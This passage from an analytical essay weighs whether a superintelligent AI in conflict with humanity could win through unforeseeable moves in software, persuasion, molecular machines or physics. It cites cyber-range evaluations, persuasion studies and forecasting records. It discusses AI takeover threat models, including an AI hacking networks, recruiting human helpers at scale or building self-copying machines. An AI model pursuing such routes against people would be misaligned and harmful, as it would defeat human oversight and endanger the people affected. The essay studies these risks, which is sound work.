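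The other argument generalizes from history. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, although humans had the same brains in both. Every earlier generation lacked important facts, and it would be odd if ours were the first to have them all.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of how likely this is. If something has happened on all of n occasions, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If each of the last ten centuries produced techniques that the century before would not have recognised, the chance that the next one will do so is 11/12, or about 92%. But the rule assumes that the centuries are interchangeable, and the growth of science is a reason to think they are not.

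Surprises about the basic laws of physics have probably become rarer, at least those that affect ordinary matter. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* points out that Greek philosophers in the 5th century BCE already thought the Earth was a sphere, and that Newton improved on this by modelling it as an ellipsoid. The correction was small, since the Earth's polar and equatorial radii differ by about 0.3%. The essay predicts that a superintelligence would refine human knowledge in a similar way, and that people would not find its advice to be "unrecognizable magic".

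This is a good argument about laws, but it does not apply to their consequences. The Greeks were right about the shape of the Earth, but that did not help them foresee refrigeration. New knowledge can even increase the number of things left to work out. For instance, doubling the number of known materials roughly quadruples the number of pairs to combine. Most combinations will be dull, so the number of untried ones is a poor measure of how many surprises remain, but there is no obvious reason to think surprises are running out.

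The history of the air conditioner is a fairer test of the induction than the jump from the 10th century to the 20th. In the 1750s William Cullen produced cold by boiling ether under reduced pressure. Jacob Perkins patented a machine with a compressor, condenser and expansion valve in 1834, and Willis Carrier designed the first modern air-conditioning system in 1902. A well-read engineer of 1840 would have understood most of the drawing that baffled the 10th-century observer. People who know general laws can judge many machines they would never have invented. This makes modern humans harder to surprise than their ancestors, although experts can still misjudge a recipe, as they did with the ceramic of 1986.

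The induction also depends on how far ahead the AI is. If its knowledge were ten years ahead of human research, experts would probably recognise most of its designs. If it were several centuries ahead, the comparison with the 10th century would be much more apt. A superintelligence by definition thinks better than humanity, but the definition doesn't specify how many new facts it has had the chance to learn.

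### What people can rule out

People understand some other domains precisely enough to set firm limits on what any mind could do. For example, they can say that no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals because they know what the change would require. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus, and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around the nucleus, with energies of a few electronvolts per atom, whereas changing the nucleus usually involves millions of electronvolts. Greater intelligence would not change what chemical reactions can do.

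The wording of such limits matters. A chemist in 1850 who said that nobody could ever make gold from lead would have been wrong, because physicists have since made tiny amounts with particle accelerators. The claim that no chemical reaction can turn lead into gold has held up because it specifies the method as well as the goal.

A limit on what can happen can be reassuring when people know the laws behind it, as a calculation at Los Alamos shows. Idle Words' talk *Superintelligence* describes the worry among the American scientists designing the first atomic bomb there that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and the physicists calculated whether this reaction could sustain itself. They found a satisfactory margin of safety. The speaker thinks they could trust the answer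 because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. Physicists had known about the atomic nucleus for only about three decades, so even a young field can support a firm limit.

But the calculation had to rule out only one reaction, not every possible route to victory. Some physical laws do limit every route. No machine can create energy from nothing, for example. Yet laws this broad still leave many ways for one side to defeat the other in a war on Earth, and human armies have always won their wars within them.

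People easily mistake not knowing how something could be done for knowing that it can't be done. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a chimp who feels safe from humans at the top of a tree because he could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. He can't think of a way humans could reach him, but he knows of no law that prevents it. The chemist's confidence about gold has a much better basis, and anyone who calls an AI's possible action "physically impossible" should be able to say whether their confidence is more like the chemist's or the chimp's.

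The other argument against unlimited surprises is that we see no aliens, although the universe appears to have had time and room for many civilisations. This puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, would be deeper if faster-than-light travel were possible, because civilisations in very distant galaxies could then have reached us too.

How strongly an apparently empty sky counts against faster-than-light travel depends on guesses. Suppose someone gives such travel a 10% chance of being possible, and thinks the sky is half as likely to look empty if it is possible as if it is not. Bayes' rule then lowers that chance to (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1), or about 5%. If civilisations are extremely rare, the sky would look empty either way, and the evidence would be weaker still.

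This argument is evidence only against powers that would be noticeable across interstellar distances. An alien AI that took over its planet with some unexpected use of biology might have left no sign we could see. The paradox is therefore relevant to what a superintelligence might do over millions of years, but has almost no bearing on a conflict on Earth.

### Can the weaker side learn it?

The 10th-century observer had a modern human brain, so a few years of teaching would have supplied the facts needed to understand an air conditioner, but no amount of teaching would enable a chimp to understand one. It is unclear whether humans faced with a superintelligence's knowledge would be more like the observer or the chimp.

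Chess provides the only direct evidence considered here. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts represented in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

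They represented each concept as a direction in the space of numbers that the network computes for a position. They found these directions by comparing AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines it had considered and rejected. A direction had to score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, while using as few of the network's numbers as possible. They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

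This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and some that fitted only a single position. To select useful ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could explain them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

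The grandmasters first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
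| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, and is better because the pawn move has weakened Black's king. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. A grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's plans for the same concept "not natural".

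Schut and colleagues present this only as a proof of concept. They note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that the experience may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for odd moves. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores changed by whole numbers, rising for eight of the 13 concepts and falling for two, so an average gain of 0.85 should have a standard error of at least 0.3. Even then, chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gain, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

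Even so, the study suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman program knows. The researchers extracted the concepts from AlphaZero's network without any explanation from the program. People in a conflict with an AI might try something similar if they had access to its internals. But the grandmasters already knew every rule of the game, had time to study, and had nobody trying to mislead them. The researchers had also selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another program. With all these advantages, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

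Premise 3 requires only that people don't learn the missing facts in time. If an AI's plan depended on something a good student could master in five years, the AI would still be strongly uncontainable in a conflict that lasted a month.

### What nobody can imagine

Some things may be impossible to teach to humans. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, distinguishes these from things that are merely unknown. Nobody will ever find out how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand the question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of what a question is. Wolpert asks whether there are ideas humans cannot conceive of that are as basic to understanding reality as the idea of a question.

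One reason he suspects this is the form of human science. All of mathematics, and so all of physics, consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language, which people evolved to talk to one another, has the same form. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if this were also exactly the form needed to describe the whole of reality. An ant that understood the world through scent trails might be equally impressed by how well the trails described everything it could detect.

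Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and all of them lacked the abilities needed to understand reality fully. Applying a rule like Laplace's to this record suggests that humans almost certainly lack them too. But the same reasoning would suggest that humans almost certainly can't do algebra, since no other species can. Humans are too different from other species for this record to establish whether we have these abilities, though his conclusion could still be true.

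Wolpert also points out that his essay is a finite string of symbols, so by its own argument it may leave out something that would refute it. He replies to this objection that mathematicians are in a similar position. Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians still trust their theorems. The mere possibility of an unseen refutation is not a reason to reject an argument. This defence is fair, but the same reasoning implies that we shouldn't expect inconceivable ideas just because they are possible.

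He thinks the answer might come from minds with greater abilities than ours, including future AIs, and suggests asking them. If such ideas exist and an AI could use them, it would have strategies that no human could understand, even with unlimited time and a patient teacher. But the argument that an AI would win requires only facts that humans could learn but haven't yet, and the number of such facts varies greatly from field to field.

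## How well humans know software, minds, molecules and physics

An AI in conflict with humanity would work mainly through software, people and physical materials, and the laws of physics would limit everything it did. Humans understand some of these four domains much better than others. The AI could win with a move nobody expects only if at least one domain contains a consequence that humans have not worked out and that is powerful enough to settle the conflict.

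### Software

Software can surprise people even though they wrote all of its rules, unlike those of minds, molecules and physics. An engineer can look up exactly what each instruction in a program does, but nobody can follow every combination of instructions and inputs. A program with only 100 yes-or-no settings has 2^100 combinations, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Programmers therefore test the cases they think of, and attackers look for cases the programmers missed.

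As a result, flaws can survive for decades. Shellshock, a flaw in a program that runs typed commands on many of the world's servers, entered the code in 1989. Anyone could read the code, but nobody reported the flaw until 2014.

Mathematical proof can do better than testing. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about twenty person-years and covered some 8,700 lines of code, whereas the core of Linux has tens of millions. It also assumed that the hardware works as described. In 2018 researchers announced that most modern processors could leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, a flaw that chip designers had overlooked for about two decades.

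AI systems have become good at this kind of search. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, the company withheld the details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so outsiders cannot check the total. Some independent support comes from a test by the security firm XBOW, in which Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than an earlier Claude model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In OpenAI's own test, its GPT-6 Astra later found several unknown flaws in an operating system and produced a working attack on the system's hardened core within 12 hours, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply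 Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has tracked this ability for several years. The best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level security tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of a set of expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

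Such tasks are short and separate, while a real intrusion is a long series of steps, and failing at one can stop the whole attack. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One of them requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. But AISI's ranges at that time had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

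AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. A security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no route planted by the designers for the model to find. Each model began with access to the network but no login details, and had one objective, to gain administrator control of the research section.

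| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the oldest) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have at most about a one in twenty chance of doing this. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

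The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse and some of the network's usual protections. The network had automatic defences but no security team. A router setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes this as beginning from a position of assumed compromise. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

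The result matters for premise 3 mainly because specialists designed and reviewed the network and still did not know a way through it. Part of the way through depended on a mistake they had made with the router. That makes the result a poorer test of the intended design, but real networks are full of mistakes too. The result falls short of strong uncontainability because people could recognise the moves they had overlooked once they saw them, and AISI could explain afterwards what the models had done.

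Other tests show the current limits of this ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges set by the security lab Irregular, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no success against fully hardened targets. The two models scored almost the same, 52% and 51%, on tasks that required them to avoid detection, a skill an AI would need against alert opponents.

OpenAI nevertheless treats Astra as having reached its "Critical" level for cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can reach this level by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The disagreement with Irregular may be mostly about what counts as "hardened", since there is no agreed measure.

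Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and in the long run this may help them more than attackers, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. In the short run, finding flaws seems to be faster than repairing them, judging by Anthropic's figure of 99%. An attacker who controls a machine can still only make it do what it is physically able to do. A software flaw can't open a valve that turns only by hand, for example. The owners of a compromised system can also usually switch it off, though how much disruption this causes depends on how much they rely on it.

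### Minds

Nobody wrote the rules of the human mind, and psychologists have found only some of them. Most of what they know describes averages and is a poor guide to what a particular person will do.

Minds can respond strongly to things that evolution never prepared them for. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In the 1940s the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands, which looks nothing like a gull to a human. Someone trying to influence a gull chick would be unlikely to think of the rod without experiments. It is an open question whether anything similar works on people, and how strongly.

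An AI would also need information about the person it wanted to influence. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, imagines an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and gets one chance to guess their password. Even if the AI learned that the password was the name of the employee's first cat, it would still have to work out what a stranger named a kitten twenty years ago. The chat almost certainly contains no trace of the name, and without that information the AI couldn't work it out, however intelligent it was.

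The best measurements of what current AI can do come from a study of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. Another group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' change in agreement with that group's.

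The 56 human experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They also had good reason to try hard, because they were competing for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
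| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. The other rows use the AI's average over three experiments. Within the first experiment alone, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.)

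During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

When the researchers limited the AI to replies of roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

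The study is therefore better evidence for premise 4 than for premise 3. The AI won by doing what people already do, but faster and in greater quantity, and nothing in the results suggests it found a hidden weakness in human psychology. It also had little reason to look for one, because the researchers had told it to persuade by providing information. An AI that could experiment on millions of people might find methods that did not appear in these conversations.

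The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group. Talking to the AI increased it by about 21 pence, three times as much. But persuading people to give an extra 14 pence from money they received minutes earlier falls far short of making them act against their own interests.

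The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Unlike persuading someone in a debate, controlling a person would require getting them to make a sacrifice, probably more than once, and to keep quiet about it while friends, colleagues or the police gave them reasons to stop. The study's participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger, and the AI had no competition for their attention. But the AI could not build a relationship over months, offer payment or make threats, so the study may understate what an AI could do with more time and other means.

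An AI might not need to control any particular person if it could approach a great many. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in 10,000 would do something seriously harmful for a persuasive stranger, and that one in 1,000 would report the attempt. An AI that approached ten million people would find 1,000 helpers but set off 10,000 reports. This method suits a plan that any helper can carry out and that authorities cannot quickly trace to a single source. It is much less useful if the plan depends on the few people who guard a particular building or hold a particular key, because the AI could not move on to someone easier to persuade.

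### Molecules

Chemists know the laws that govern molecules almost perfectly, but they often cannot work out what follows from those laws. In 1986, for example, physicists were surprised to learn that a ceramic could superconduct at a higher temperature than any material known before it.

Proponents of the argument think that this gap hides machines far more powerful than any humans have built. The online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies begins with existing machines such as an alga, a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that copies itself, typically in less than a day. Its ribosomes are molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble the corresponding protein. The same kind of ribosome, given different instructions, helps to build a porcupine or a fruit fly. Proteins can also direct the construction of non-protein materials, such as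 bone and wood.

Algae prove that microscopic, self-copying, programmable factories are physically possible. They are weaker evidence that machines could outdo living things. Algae grow only as fast as light and nutrients allow, other organisms eat them, and in more than a billion years they have not displaced all other life. To gain a decisive advantage, the AI would need designs that biology has never produced, and anyone making the argument would need a reason to think such designs exist.

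Yudkowsky and Soares find that reason in how evolution works. A new mutation spreads slowly even when it is useful. If it raises reproductive success by a fraction s in a population of N, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread to everyone. For s = 3% and N = 100,000, this is 768 generations. The companion gives 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but its own formula gives 921. The larger number would be right for an advantage of 1%. Most such mutations die out by chance in their first generations, since a 3% advantage gives a new mutation only about a 6% probability of surviving them.

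Evolution also rarely produces designs that need several changes at once. Suppose a useful structure requires five genes, each carried by 10% of a population, and none of them helps without the others. Only one individual in 100,000 would have all five, and its offspring would soon lose the combination. So evolution mostly produces designs reachable through small steps, each useful in itself. For example, the nerve between a giraffe's brain and its larynx runs down the whole neck, round an artery near the heart and back up, about fifteen feet in all. The route was direct in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and no single useful mutation would straighten it.

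Evolution's reliance on random changes also affects its materials. Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, so a random change can easily produce a slightly different protein that still works. A structure with strong bonds throughout, like diamond, would be sturdier but much harder to improve through random changes. Engineers don't have to rely on such changes, and their aircraft already carry about ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds.

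This is a convincing case that better molecular machines are possible in principle. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler analysed what such machines might do. He imagined factories that would guide reactive molecules into exact positions. It is unclear whether anyone, including a superintelligence, could develop such machines from today's technology.

titotal looked at what happened when scientists tried. In the early 2000s a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build structures from diamond and similar materials, one small piece at a time. They hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Almost all of their work was theoretical. In one simulation, a tool was supposed to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but in four out of five attempts it pulled them off again. A later, more detailed simulation reported success every time, which titotal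 found hard to believe.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months because diamond surfaces are so hard to image at this scale that the team could not have seen whether an attempt had worked. None of the calculations had predicted this obstacle. The team had some success with silicon, but by the early 2010s the project had faded away without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal guessed that, at the current pace of research, factories of the kind Drexler imagined were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

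A superintelligence would not work at the current pace, so titotal's second objection, about the amount of computation needed, is more important. In quantum mechanics, every electron's behaviour depends on every other electron's. To describe N electrons exactly on a grid with K points in each direction, a computer has to store about K^(3N) numbers. Even for a small piece of table salt with 28 electrons and a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, that is 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

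Physicists therefore use approximations, but these also come to require a lot of computation. titotal compared a fast method with a more accurate one, assuming a supercomputer takes one minute to handle 100 electrons with the fast method.

| Electrons | Fast method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

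Each tenfold increase in electrons multiplies the computation required by 1,000 for the fast method and by 10,000 for the accurate one. titotal compared their accuracy using the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which helps determine the colour of an LED. The fast method often gets it wrong by a factor of two. The accurate method was still 8% out for diamond, one of the simplest crystals. A ribosome contains more than 100,000 atoms and even more electrons, so calculating its behaviour this way is infeasible. titotal concluded that an AI could not design a chain of new molecular machines by thought alone and expect all of them to work the first time. It would have to experiment, which takes time and could expose it.

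The objection is strong against a plan that needs exact predictions, but engineers often manage without them. Aircraft engineers chose wing shapes that would work even if their estimates were somewhat wrong, without solving the equations for every atom. DeepMind's protein-folding system learned patterns from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, instead of solving the equations for electrons. Such shortcuts can take far less computation than exact calculation, but they depend on data, and most of the data needed for machines unlike anything in nature do not exist yet.

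Proponents reply that the failure of diamond in one small project is weak evidence about the whole field. Drexler had used diamond largely as a difficult test case, and many other materials remain. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that a thousand failed designs do not matter if one works. It also acknowledges that an early superintelligence might not get near the physical limits, and says its prediction of success is only a best guess. In 1981, Drexler proposed a path that starts with specially designed proteins and uses them to make better tools. The main obstacle for decades was the difficulty of designing proteins, and he argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has removed it by making the design much easier. But he too thinks that "the chain of required developments remains long" and expects it to pass through several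 generations of materials and devices.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Neither thinks that physics forbids much better molecular machines, and neither knows a short way to build them. They disagree about how many experiments a superintelligence would need. The failed diamond project can't answer that question, because only a few human researchers worked on it, with little money.

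### Physics

Physical laws limit any agent, however intelligent, because they describe what matter does regardless of who is arranging it. For example, a heat engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and releases it at T_cold can turn at most the following share of the heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

A heat engine running between 600°C and 20°C can turn at most about 66% of its heat into work. The best steam power stations that run at such temperatures already reach roughly 45%, so a superintelligence could get less than 1.5 times as much work from the same fuel in such an engine. It could choose a hotter engine or a different source of energy, but similar limits would apply.

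Scientists have revised their laws before, but a new law has to agree with the old one wherever experiments had already confirmed it. Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but for an airliner at cruising speed the two theories differ by less than one part in a trillion, so engineers still design airliners with Newton's equations. A superintelligence might well find a deeper theory than today's, but that theory's predictions for a power station built from ordinary steel would not be noticeably different.

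New laws matter in practice when they reveal something earlier experiments missed altogether. The discovery of radioactivity in 1896 eventually led to an energy source that releases millions of times more energy than burning the same mass of coal. Existing chemistry remained correct but did not cover nuclear reactions.

Another discovery like this is possible, but physicists have good reasons to think it would be harder to use. A new force that could drive a machine made of ordinary atoms should also disturb ordinary atoms, and physicists have measured some of their properties to better than one part in a trillion. The remaining unknowns mostly concern extreme energies, the very early universe, or dark matter, which seems to pass through the Earth almost without touching it. Studying them usually takes enormous equipment that would be hard to hide.

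The writer who would bet his savings on AlphaZero against the world's grandmasters goes further and predicts that future energy technology will look familiar. An AI would have to get its energy from a source such as sunlight, fuels, the heat of the Earth, nuclear reactions or the tides, and then carry it to where it is needed. Even fusion plants, superconducting cables or wireless power would be ideas that people had already considered.

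A 1959 calculation by the physicist Richard Feynman lends this some historical support. He worked out from the size of atoms that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. The companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that a modern memory card holds only a fifty-seventh as much in a larger space. Feynman could see more than sixty years ahead because he asked what the laws of physics allowed and left others to find a method.

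But considering a technology is much easier than being ready for it. People had considered flying machines for centuries before anyone built a good one, and this would have been little help to an army that suddenly faced bombers. Knowing about energy sources helps defenders in a more practical way. Any large industry uses a great deal of energy and gives off almost all of it as heat, which satellites can detect, so an AI would find it hard to keep a rival economy secret. But writing a few lines of code or talking to one official takes almost no energy, so the need for energy does little to prevent a small action with large effects.

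### Where a decisive surprise has most room

Molecules leave the most room for a surprising and decisive move. Humans know the laws that govern molecules but can rarely calculate what follows from them, and living things show that small machines can copy themselves and build large structures. A new machine of this kind would act directly on the physical world, so people could not stop it by switching off a computer. These possibilities may be difficult to exploit, because every important step probably needs experiments, and the best-known attempt to explore them failed early. A superintelligence with only a week to act might therefore gain nothing from them.

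Software ranks next, below molecules, because people can recognise a software attack afterwards, repair the flaws and run some essential services by hand. It has the best evidence of surprises, since specialists have watched AI systems find routes through a network that the specialists had reviewed themselves. An attack could also begin within hours. How decisive it could be depends on how many essential services still work without computers, and that number is probably falling.

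Minds are harder to place, but they belong below software unless there is evidence of a much stronger influence than has been measured so far. Current AI persuades better than experts mainly because it writes faster, and most of the persuasive effect is gone within a year. A method that worked on thousands of people would also be difficult to keep secret, because people talk to one another. Someone could still reasonably put minds first, because people control the armies, laboratories and power switches, and an AI that could reliably control the right few people might not need anything else.

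Of the four fields, physics is the least likely to hold surprises that a superintelligence could use. A new law would need effects strong enough to matter in a conflict on Earth, yet have gone undetected through more than a century of precise measurement. Even a superintelligence would probably have to win with the physics humans already know.

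## How well past forecasters foresaw new weapons

Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares comparing humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. An officer in that regiment who learned that his opponents came from 2025 could reasonably have expected to lose, because firearms had improved a great deal since 1625 and he had no reason to think the improvement would stop. But he could not have described a guided missile or a drone.

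In the comparison, people can therefore predict who wins but supposedly can't predict the weapons. Researchers have tested predictions about weapons by scoring old forecasts, though most looked only a few decades ahead.

### Forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020

After the Soviet Union collapsed, several writers published forecasts of what warfare would be like in 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked how many had come true. Both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000, dropped any without specific technologies or a clear date, and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, the findings of an Army study project, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

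From these they took 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, and anything too vague or too secret to judge. They also removed the writers' caveats, so a technology that one writer thought possible if research went well became an unconditional prediction.

Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements, each judging only those in fields they knew. A statement scored 1 if a finished system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, or if someone was selling the technology or using it, even experimentally. It scored 0 if none of this had happened, though the scientists could give partial credit. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

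The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 were at least half true.

| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weapons aimed at targets in direct view | 0.50 |
| Weapons aimed at targets out of view | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Sensors | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |

The first four rows, which concern physical effects, average 0.65 together, and the last three, which concern information, average 0.87. Kott and Perconti calculated that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, or about 3.5% of the time if half-true statements count as failures. Their calculation treats the statements as independent, but many of the command and control forecasts describe parts of one idea, a constantly updated electronic picture of the battlefield that forces share. Those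 forecasts would probably have succeeded or failed together, so the percentages overstate the evidence for a difference.

The low score in the first row is also partly due to contradictory predictions. One statement predicted that combat aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another predicted that no ground or air vehicle would have laser weapons. There is a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. One statement in each pair had to be wrong, so four of the nine statements in this category would average about one half whatever happened. The contradictions do show that well-informed writers could know about the same technology and still disagree about whether it would be ready in 25 years.

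Kott and Perconti (2025) returned to the subject for the NATO Defense College in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* They put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. The figure is the same as in 2018 and probably rests on the same 81 statements, so it should not count as a second test.

### The weapons nobody named

A score of 0.76 measures how accurate people's forecasts were, but not how many important weapons appeared that no one had forecast. Suppose ten new kinds of weapon appear over 30 years, and a forecaster names three of them and one that never arrives. By Kott and Perconti's method she would score 0.75, although she missed seven of the ten.

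Kott and Perconti call this gap perhaps a far more profound limitation than the difficulties of scoring. They warn that a country that misses a critical technology could face "a catastrophic surprise". The 1825 comparison is about such surprises, so a high score for the forecasts people did make cannot refute it. Leaving out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons also removed some of the technologies most likely to decide a war.

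Some of the forecasts were also easy. One was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, and another was that unmanned aircraft would serve as scouts, as they already had in the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody asked ordinary officers in the 1990s to judge the same 81 statements, so we can't tell how much better the forecasts did than common sense.

An older and bolder set of forecasts did worse. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them good and timely. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, but 50% or less were correct in each of the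 other eight fields, including defence.

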